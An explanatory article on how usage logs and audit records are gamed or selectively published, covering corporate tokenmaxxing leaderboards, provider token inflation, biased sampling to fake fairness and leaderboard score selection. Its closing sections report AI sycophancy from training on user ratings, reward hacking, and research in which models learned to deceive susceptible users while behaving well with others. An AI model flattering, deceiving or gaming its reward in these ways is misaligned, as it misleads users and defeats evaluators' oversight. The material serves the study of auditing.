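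A token is about four characters of text, so 281 billion tokens is more than anyone could type or read in a month. Counts like this come from AI agents, which work through a task in steps and typically resend the whole conversation to the model each time. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens in each of 10 steps. The model processes 1,000 tokens in the first step, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. If the agent splits the same work into 20 steps of 500 tokens, the total nearly doubles to 105,000, although the conversation is the same length.

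The cost of this usage is uncertain. Munis calculated that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. At that price, the company's total would be about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated the total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, but thought Meta might have paid $100 million or more after discounts.

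Claudeonomics went offline within two days of the first news report. A notice on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said that the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) later attributed the closure to concerns about rewarding token consumption, but neither the notice nor Meta's statement mentions this. Meta reportedly also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

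*"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, published by The Decoder, reports that Amazon had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards early in 2026. Employees also built their own ranking, KiroRank, which scored activity on Amazon's coding platform, Kiro. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a trial version used by only some employees. The company closed it on 29 May. By then Amazon had restricted its own statistics so that only employees and their managers could see individual figures, according to a summary of the Financial Times' *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure*.

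### How employees raised their counts

The rankings and their withdrawal are well documented, but most of the evidence of gaming comes from anonymous employees, and some of it is second-hand. In Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), a republished Financial Times report, some Amazon employees said that colleagues were running unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* lends this some support. It reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said that KiroRank had created extra costs. None of these accounts gives the share of Amazon's tokens used for pointless work.

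The most detailed first-hand account comes from a Microsoft engineer who spoke to Gergely. The engineer asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody intended to use, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to reach the top of the ranking.

A Salesforce engineer described similar pressure to avoid spending too little. A small display on employees' computers showed their spending on AI tools, updated every 15 minutes, next to a minimum expected amount. At the time, the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, both coding tools. Employees could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed to spend slightly more than average. This creates a feedback loop, because their spending raises the average. If every employee spent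 5% more than the previous week's average, the average would double in about 14 weeks.

Amazon told employees that the counts would not affect their performance reviews. But Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, notes that several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Both accounts may be accurate, since a manager who can see a number may be influenced by it even if it has no place in the formal review. Employees only need to suspect this to change what they do. At Meta, the counts were more closely tied to pay, though still indirectly. The head of human resources had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the company had introduced much larger bonuses for its highest performers. Employees can show a manager a high token count more easily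 than they can show impact.

### What happens to a score during leave

An employee's count can also fall for reasons unrelated to how they choose to use AI. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over how it selected staff for about 8,000 layoffs. The complaint alleges that Meta drew on keystroke and activity data, token-usage dashboards and algorithmically assisted performance rankings (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*). All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. Their central claim is that employees on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores and that Meta made no allowance for this (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

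Suppose two employees each use 30 million tokens a month when they are at work, but the second spends three months of a six-month review period on parental leave. The log shows totals of 180 million and 90 million tokens, although their working habits are identical. Dividing by months worked gives 30 million a month for both. A ranking based on the past 30 days would put the second employee at zero if the leave covered all 30 days.

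Whether Meta used the scores in this way is disputed. Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs but found that the case raised "serious questions", according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026). A Meta human resources director told the court in a declaration that business leaders, not AI, chose whom to lay off, using criteria such as job level, tenure, location and past performance ratings. She did not list token counts, but they could have affected the choices indirectly if managers considered AI use when giving the earlier ratings.

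The answer may never become public. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) explains that the employees had agreed to settle disputes through confidential arbitration. They also had little direct evidence because, in the judge's words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened."

### The case for counting use

*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, a research programme that studies what makes software teams effective, explains why companies had a reason to count tokens. About 30% of the developers in a DORA survey trusted AI output only a little or not at all. A team cannot benefit from a tool its members refuse to try, and a leaderboard of token use is a fairly low-stakes way to get them to experiment. It can also identify heavy users who have found good methods and could teach their colleagues.

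Conaway nevertheless concludes that the disadvantages are greater. Rankings encourage make-work, and some developers reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves so that colleagues cannot catch up. She recommends looking at use by team, application or type of task instead of comparing individuals. In a survey of practitioners by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% said that their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% called this ineffective for judging real value. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether token use predicted output.

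Shopify, an online commerce company, seems to have kept most of the benefits. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talks to the biggest spenders to find out what they are building. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When an employee's spending suddenly jumps, it cuts off their access until they renew it, which has caught runaway agents. The evidence is Thawar's own account, but the method is sensible because anyone generating tokens for show would have to explain them to him.

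Amazon changed its guidance in October 2026 but kept measuring AI use. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs, but also writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He says engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why, and he calls this "a finding, not a failing". In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that managers should look at people around the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use, to learn why the low users use so little and whether the high users' output has grown in line with their use.

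Checking the 90th percentile should catch an employee who leaves agents running all night, but it would miss the behaviour described at Salesforce, where people aimed just above the average. The memo also says it is appropriate to use these measures "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career. That is unlikely to reassure employees who suspected in May that managers were watching their counts.

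The correlation between tokens and output does not settle the matter either, since it may only reflect which teams have work that suits AI.

### How to tell whether logged use became useful work

Better evidence would link token use to work that someone accepted and kept. Conaway suggests tracking the cost per accepted code change and how often developers have to redo work. Ankit Jain, a company founder interviewed by LeadDev, adds the share of AI-assisted changes that cause faults and the time people spend reviewing them.

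Suppose a team's use rises from 100 million to 300 million tokens a week. Its accepted changes rise from 50 to 60 a week, but the number it later reverses rises from 5 to 12, so it keeps 48 changes instead of 45. Its token score has tripled, while its lasting output has grown by about 7%. Each lasting change now takes 6.25 million tokens, up from about 2.2 million.

Employees can game this measure too, for example by splitting one change into several. A company would also need to check the size and value of the changes and compare the team with similar teams that had no ranking.

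Withdrawing a leaderboard provides another test, because employees should then stop any use that served only to raise their rank and continue the use that helps them with their work. Meta and Amazon could look for a drop in their logs from April and May 2026. The drop would give only a rough estimate of how much use was for the ranking, because some employees may have kept up their use in case managers were still watching, and new models and tools also change consumption.

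### Avoiding the log

Other people do less when they are recorded. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect when surveillance discourages lawful behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's extensive monitoring of the internet, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He used an interrupted time series, which fits separate trends before and after an event and tests for a jump between them. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA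 surveillance. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter, and they were still below 2.5 million a year later.

Part of the fall may have been interest in terrorism returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The page counts also left out Wikipedia's mobile site at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney compared the sensitive articles with other groups of articles, which helps to rule out a general fall in traffic but not the effect of events that changed only interest in terrorism.

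Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches for sensitive and less sensitive terms before and after the same disclosures. Raters judged how likely each term was to get a person into trouble with the government and how personally sensitive it was. An early version of the study covered 282 terms in 11 countries and found that American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble fell by about 2.2 percentage points. The later version covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that were sensitive in both ways, and searches about health accounted for part of the effect.

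Comparing terms within the same country removes many influences that affect all searches alike. But the data came from Google Trends, which reports relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so a rise in other searches can make a term appear to decline. Some people may also have switched to another search engine, so a fall on Google doesn't show that people stopped looking for the information.

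Both studies concern fear of a government, but an employee using a company chatbot is more likely to worry about a manager. Almog (2025) tested this more directly in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images using AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback affected whether they would get more work. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse. They feared that relying on it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

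When observed, these workers reacted in the opposite way from the engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce, probably because they thought the observer wanted to see something different. Announcing that a company records AI use could therefore raise the count in a department where managers praise AI and lower it in one where managers consider it a shortcut.

Almog measured whether workers accepted recommendations, so the experiment does not show how people reword their questions when they know someone may read them. Studying prompts would be difficult because researchers would have to record what people type when they believe nobody is recording it. They could ask volunteers to store their own chats and donate them afterwards, but people who agree to this are probably less worried about privacy than most.

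### Moving to unlogged channels

Some people move to asking the same questions where the employer or auditor cannot see them. An employee can use a personal account, and a ChatGPT user can open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI leaves out of its published misbehaviour rates. Cyberhaven, a data-security company, reported in *Shadow AI* (2024) that about 74% of workplace ChatGPT use went through non-corporate accounts. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of the employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work.

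Neither figure shows that people moved because of logging. Many employers had no corporate ChatGPT account in 2024, and employees may hide their use because the company forbids it or because they want credit for the work. The evidence would be stronger if use of personal accounts or temporary chats rose just after an employer announced that it would review conversations, and did not rise similarly at companies that made no announcement.

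### How inflation and avoidance distort a score

For a score that counts use, such as tokens per employee, the two responses work in opposite directions. Let U be the amount of useful AI use, c the share of it that goes through logged channels, and W the use that people generate only to raise their count. The logged total is

**L = c × U + W**

and its error as a measure of useful use is

**L − U = W − (1 − c) × U**

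Suppose a department's employees use 100 million tokens a month for useful work. If they do all of that work on logged accounts and add 60 million tokens of make-work, the log shows 160 million. If they add no make-work but do 40% of their useful work on personal accounts, it shows 60 million. If they do 40% on personal accounts and add 40 million tokens of make-work, it shows 100 million. This equals the number of tokens used for useful work, but 40% of the logged tokens are make-work and 40% of the useful ones are missing.

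When people give up a question instead of asking it elsewhere, actual use (U) falls. The log records this decline accurately, but an employer who takes it as a lack of interest in the tool is misreading it.

A misbehaviour rate is different because both responses can lower it. Suppose a log contains 90,000 ordinary turns, of which 90 are bad, and 10,000 turns on sensitive subjects, of which 100 are bad. The rate is 190 per 100,000 turns. If employees add 50,000 trivial turns with no misbehaviour, the rate falls to about 127. If half of the sensitive conversations instead move to an unlogged account with the same model, it falls to about 147. With both changes, it falls to about 97, roughly half the original rate, although users still receive all 190 bad replies.

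## When the audited party writes, selects and releases the logs

Employees and users can distort a usage log only through the way they use the system. The provider has more power because it runs the software that writes the log, decides which records to keep, and chooses what an outside auditor sees. It can improve a score without changing its model or its customers' behaviour. Detection depends largely on whether outsiders can compare the log with an independent source.

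### Reporting more tokens than the model produced

Providers commonly charge by the token, so the token count in a log often determines the customer's bill. The customer sees the reply and the reported count, but cannot use the reply to confirm the count, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of the reply "Tangier, Morocco". If the model produces it as four tokens, with "Morocco" as a single token, a dishonest provider could report that word as "Mor", "oc" and "co", bringing the total to six. The higher count is not obviously false, because models do sometimes write a word in pieces.

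Their auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, the chances that the model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor sends the provider randomly chosen prompts and estimates, for each reply, how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To get the estimate, the auditor makes the model write the text again several times, blocks every token that would lead to different text, and weights the runs to correct for the blocking. The evidence from reply i is

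**E_i = reported tokens − estimated average**

A single positive value proves little, because an honest model sometimes uses more tokens than its average. The auditor therefore combines the evidence in a running product that starts at M₀ = 1:

**M_i = M_(i−1) × (1 + λ × E_i)**

The auditor accuses the provider if M_i ever exceeds 1/α. λ sets how much weight each reply gets, and α is the highest acceptable probability of accusing an honest provider.

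If the provider is honest, E_i averages zero, so the expected value of M stays at 1 however many replies the auditor checks. M then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. With α = 0.05 the threshold for M is 20, so the auditor will accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time, even if the auditor checks M after every reply and stops as soon as it reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every reply would produce far more false accusations.

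If the provider is cheating, M tends to grow. For one Llama model, the researchers used λ = 0.07. If every reply contained exactly one extra token, M would grow by 7% with each reply and pass 20 after 45 replies. With three extra tokens per reply, M would pass 20 after 16 replies.

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the method on simulated providers running small open models. They audited three honest providers 150 times each and never accused any of them. They caught the dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 replies, although detection times varied more when the provider reported only splits the model might plausibly have produced. The 5% guarantee requires a λ small enough that M never becomes negative for an honest provider. The researchers chose λ from 400 honest replies, so they checked this condition on a sample but did not prove it for every possible reply.

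The main obstacle is that the provider of a proprietary model would have to let the auditor use the model's probabilities. As a precedent, Artola Velasco and colleagues cite Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, but the passage they quote gives market surveillance authorities access only to the source code of high-risk systems, and only after other checks have proved insufficient. Their test also works on old bills, so if customers have saved their replies and token counts, an auditor can still catch a provider that stops cheating when it hears about an audit.

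### Making the replies longer

An exact token count can also mislead if the provider secretly makes the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this on four open models, from a hidden instruction to give more detail to retraining the model. Each method made the average reply more than ten times as long, while accuracy on test questions fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Reporting false splits, by comparison, raised the count by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

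Some of the inflated replies were repetitive enough to look suspicious. A language model acting as judge rated 25% of the retrained models' replies as natural, compared with 97% of the replies produced with a hidden instruction. If an employer ranked staff by tokens, such a scheme would raise everyone's count even though nobody had changed how they worked.

The audit that Chen and colleagues propose needs no access to the model. They noticed that a model which has already been pushed to write at length responds much less to a second push. The auditor therefore sends each question twice, the second time with a request for a longer answer. A question scores 0 if the second answer is more than 60% longer than the first, 1 if it is longer by 60% or less, and 2 if it is no longer at all. For example, an honest service might go from 100 tokens to 250, a gain of 150% that scores 0, while a manipulated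 service might go from 1,000 to 1,200, a gain of 20% that scores 1. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores, and flags the service if the total is at least 3.

To avoid detection, a provider might manipulate only some requests. Averaged over every possible share of manipulated requests, the audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a method that needs a trusted copy of the model. With 50 questions instead of 20, the audit's rate rose to 94.4%. False alarms averaged below 2% without a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and with each of two ordinary system prompts. However, the rate reached 7.3% for one model told simply that it was a helpful assistant.

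Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services that offered GPT models, and flagged seven. They stress that this does not prove deliberate manipulation, and their results suggest that some newer models may respond less to a request for length. All four services advertising GPT-4o mini scored 0, while four of the five advertising GPT-5.4 mini were flagged. Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly 3, the lowest score that triggers an alarm. Running the same audit on these models through a service known to be honest would help to distinguish manipulation from a difference between models.

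### Choosing a sample that looks fair

A provider does not have to falsify any record if it can choose which ones to publish. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, study a decision-maker, such as a lender, that releases part of its data as evidence that it treats two groups equally. An auditor measures the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions:

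**gap = |P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0)|**

Here s is the group and y = 1 means a favourable decision. A lender that approves 70% of men and 50% of women has a gap of 0.2. To hide it, the lender could publish a sample in which 60% of each group were approved. If it picks the records carelessly, the sample may contain an odd mix of incomes or ages, which somebody who knows the population could notice.

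The stealthy version makes the published sample resemble the full data as closely as possible. Suppose the lender has N records and publishes about K of them. An honest lender would give each record the same chance of selection, K/N. Call this set of chances ν, and call the dishonest lender's chances μ. The lender solves

**minimise W(μ, ν), subject to an expected k(s, y) published records for each group s and decision y**

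The lender sets the numbers k(s, y) so that the gap disappears. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving weight between records. Moving weight between two similar records adds little to the distance. A standard optimisation method solves the problem in seconds for a few thousand records.

In the first experiment, the lender approved people in one group with an income above 0.3 and people in the other with an income above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It published 200 of 1,000 records. The detector had an independent sample of 200 people, without their loan decisions, and compared incomes using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. It tested everybody together and each group separately. The published sample had a gap below 0.1. With approval rates set near 60%, each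 of the three tests raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, the rate expected for an honest sample.

The small samples helped the lender avoid detection. To raise the second group's approval rate from 50% to 60%, it had to over-represent people with incomes above 0.5 by 10 percentage points in the data it published. With about 100 people from that group in each sample, a difference typically has to be about 19 points for the test to detect it. With 1,000 in each, about 6 points would be enough, so the detector would probably have caught the fraud.

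Larger samples would not help if people with the same income sometimes get different decisions. The lender could then publish only the convenient decisions without changing the distribution of incomes. Chatbots are much closer to this case, because a model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. A provider could release a million conversations with the right mix of languages, subjects and lengths, but with most of the bad replies replaced by good replies to similar questions.

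Fukuchi and colleagues also tried the method on real data, including COMPAS records of Florida defendants whom software had scored for their risk of reoffending. These records have a well-known disparity between black and white defendants. The researchers selected 2,000 of 4,000 records in a way that greatly reduced the disparity. Their selection was indistinguishable from a random one when measured by Wasserstein distance from a separate reference sample. They got similar results with census data on income, where the disparity was between men and women.

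### Choosing which leaderboard score to publish

An audited party can also select which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators compute each model's score from the logged votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

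The best of several measured scores is likely to be too high, because a provider choosing among 20 versions of a model selects partly for luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

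LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. They also rejected a simulation in which testing several versions raised the best score by up to about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. The operators calculated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. A technical note on their objections, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

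The operators have the better argument about the size of the lucky bonus. The margins of error in the experiment imply a standard error of about 10 points per score. If 27 identical copies were tested with that much noise, the highest scorer would on average score about 20 points too high. With a standard error of 5 points, the highest scorer of 50 copies would score about 11 points too high, which matches the operators' figure. Collecting more votes reduces the noise, and a score computed only from votes cast after the choice has no lucky bonus.

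However, new votes do not reveal the scores that a company withheld. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that the operators' first reply skipped this point. If a company can quietly drop its weaker results, readers lose information about how well it builds models. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to all providers. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes, which would correct for luck but leave the other versions' scores hidden.

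Private testing also gives a company more of the leaderboard's questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from the leaderboard, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so it does not show how much the training would raise a score based on people's votes.

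### Publishing an audit under New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The law leaves the record with the audited party, which makes it a useful test of that arrangement. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

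The auditor is independent, but the data usually come from the employer's own use of the tool. Official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an employer to limit the data to one region or period if the audit explains why. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may not guess the sex or race of applicants who did not state it. The law requires no action if the results are poor, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

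Missing data alone can change the result. Suppose another 40 applicants in the example did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's rate would be 50 out of 140, or about 0.36, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 when the researchers allowed for such missing data.

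Most employers have published no audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all of it.

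These figures cannot establish the rate of lawbreaking. The law applies only if the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no relevant tool, or has done an audit and decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this situation.

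The published results are probably a flattering selection for the same reason. In an early set of 13 reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a poor result has a strong incentive to keep it private, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and made later comparisons difficult. Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies.

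The regulator did not make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to its hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The low number of recorded violations is therefore a poor measure of how many employers complied. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

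### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more emphasis on the underlying log. High-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them. Providers must also run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and analysing data on how the product performs after release to check that it still meets the law's requirements.

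These duties make it harder to claim that no record exists. But the provider still designs the logging and carries out the monitoring, and logs kept for only six months will be gone if a problem comes to light a year later. The 2024 text applied the duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools. The current consolidated text shows which date applies.

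### Fixing the log before the auditor chooses

The most direct defence against biased sampling is to let the auditor draw the sample, but this works only if the provider cannot alter or remove records first. A tamper-evident log guards against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if a single character changes. The provider publishes a code for each day's log. Afterwards the auditor picks records at random, and the provider must produce each one with proof that it was in the log when the code was published.

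If the provider has removed or altered a fraction f of the records since then, an auditor who checks n random records will hit at least one of them with probability

**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of the records are affected, an auditor who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Removing evidence of rare misbehaviour is harder to detect because it affects fewer records. A provider that removes only the 300 worst replies from a million alters 0.03% of the log, and the auditor would need about 10,000 checks for the same chance.

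A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the hash was published, but not that the record was accurate or complete in the first place. If the provider logged a false token count, the hash will still match. Conversations that the provider never logs, or moves to a product outside the audit, have no hash to check. An auditor can look for these gaps by holding test conversations through ordinary accounts and searching for them in the log. If the provider omits a random 10% of all conversations, 30 test conversations have about a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing. But they would reveal nothing if the provider omitted only the conversations of its large corporate customers. The auditor can also search the log for chats that users have made public.

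Privacy limits auditors' access to logs, because a random sample of conversations will contain medical worries and business secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few members of the audit team could inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that AI tools could summarise it for the auditors. The paper also calls for auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's.

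### Outside assessors within the companies

Someone inside a company can see how it builds its log, including the filters that determine which conversations count. An outside assessor could too, with enough access. But according to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually give assessors non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can also strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose an arrangement in which the public could receive a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full one.

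Redactions and delays can be legitimate ways to protect customers or give engineers time to fix a security flaw. They can also change what readers learn from a score. A report of 300 harmful replies means little if the company has redacted the total number of conversations, and a finding delayed by three months may describe a model that people no longer use. Assessors could reduce this risk by stating what kind of information is missing and whether it would change their conclusion.

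Even with extensive access, auditors cannot yet rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor be sure that a company had not seriously misled it. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They place the best existing practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

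Outside audits can also turn into a formality. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would oversee the auditors using government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York's hiring law has no comparable safeguard, since its auditors need no approval from the city.

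## Models trained on logged signals and models that recognise a test

The records behind an audit score can change how a language model behaves, even though the model usually cannot look up its score and decide how to respond, as an employee can with a token ranking. Developers use ratings, clicks and grader labels from usage logs to train new models, and this training reinforces whatever behaviour produced a good record. A model may also change its behaviour within a single conversation in response to signs of a test or information about which earlier answers passed.

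### How a logged rating reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and developers score each answer using several reward signals and update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

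Usage logs provide some evidence of what users like, but most replies get no rating. Developers therefore typically train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate a new reply. Any bias in the ratings can then affect training on every prompt, including prompts whose replies nobody rated.

The weight on each signal matters too. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for expected approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the total rewards are

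**candid: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 0.8 − 0.2w**

**flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w**

The candid reply earns more as long as w is below 0.5. Suppose w starts at 0.3 and the developer makes two changes that each add 0.15. The candid reply still earns more after either change alone, but after both, the flattering reply earns 0.74 and the candid reply earns 0.68, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

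A model's replies can also become training examples for its successors. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them more, and OpenAI then used some of their replies to train newer models. A habit of sounding slightly too confident could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice than talk of goblins.

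Researchers had studied the dangers of training on user approval before those dangers appeared in a major product. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, so an average over all users could easily hide the problem.

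### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked useful by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report training a version without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

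OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

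The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people would probably do well on it. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but the new reward signal had not influenced their judgement.

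OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to manual testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good.

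In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery. But some users may remain satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with them, so a separate test for sycophancy is a more reliable safeguard.

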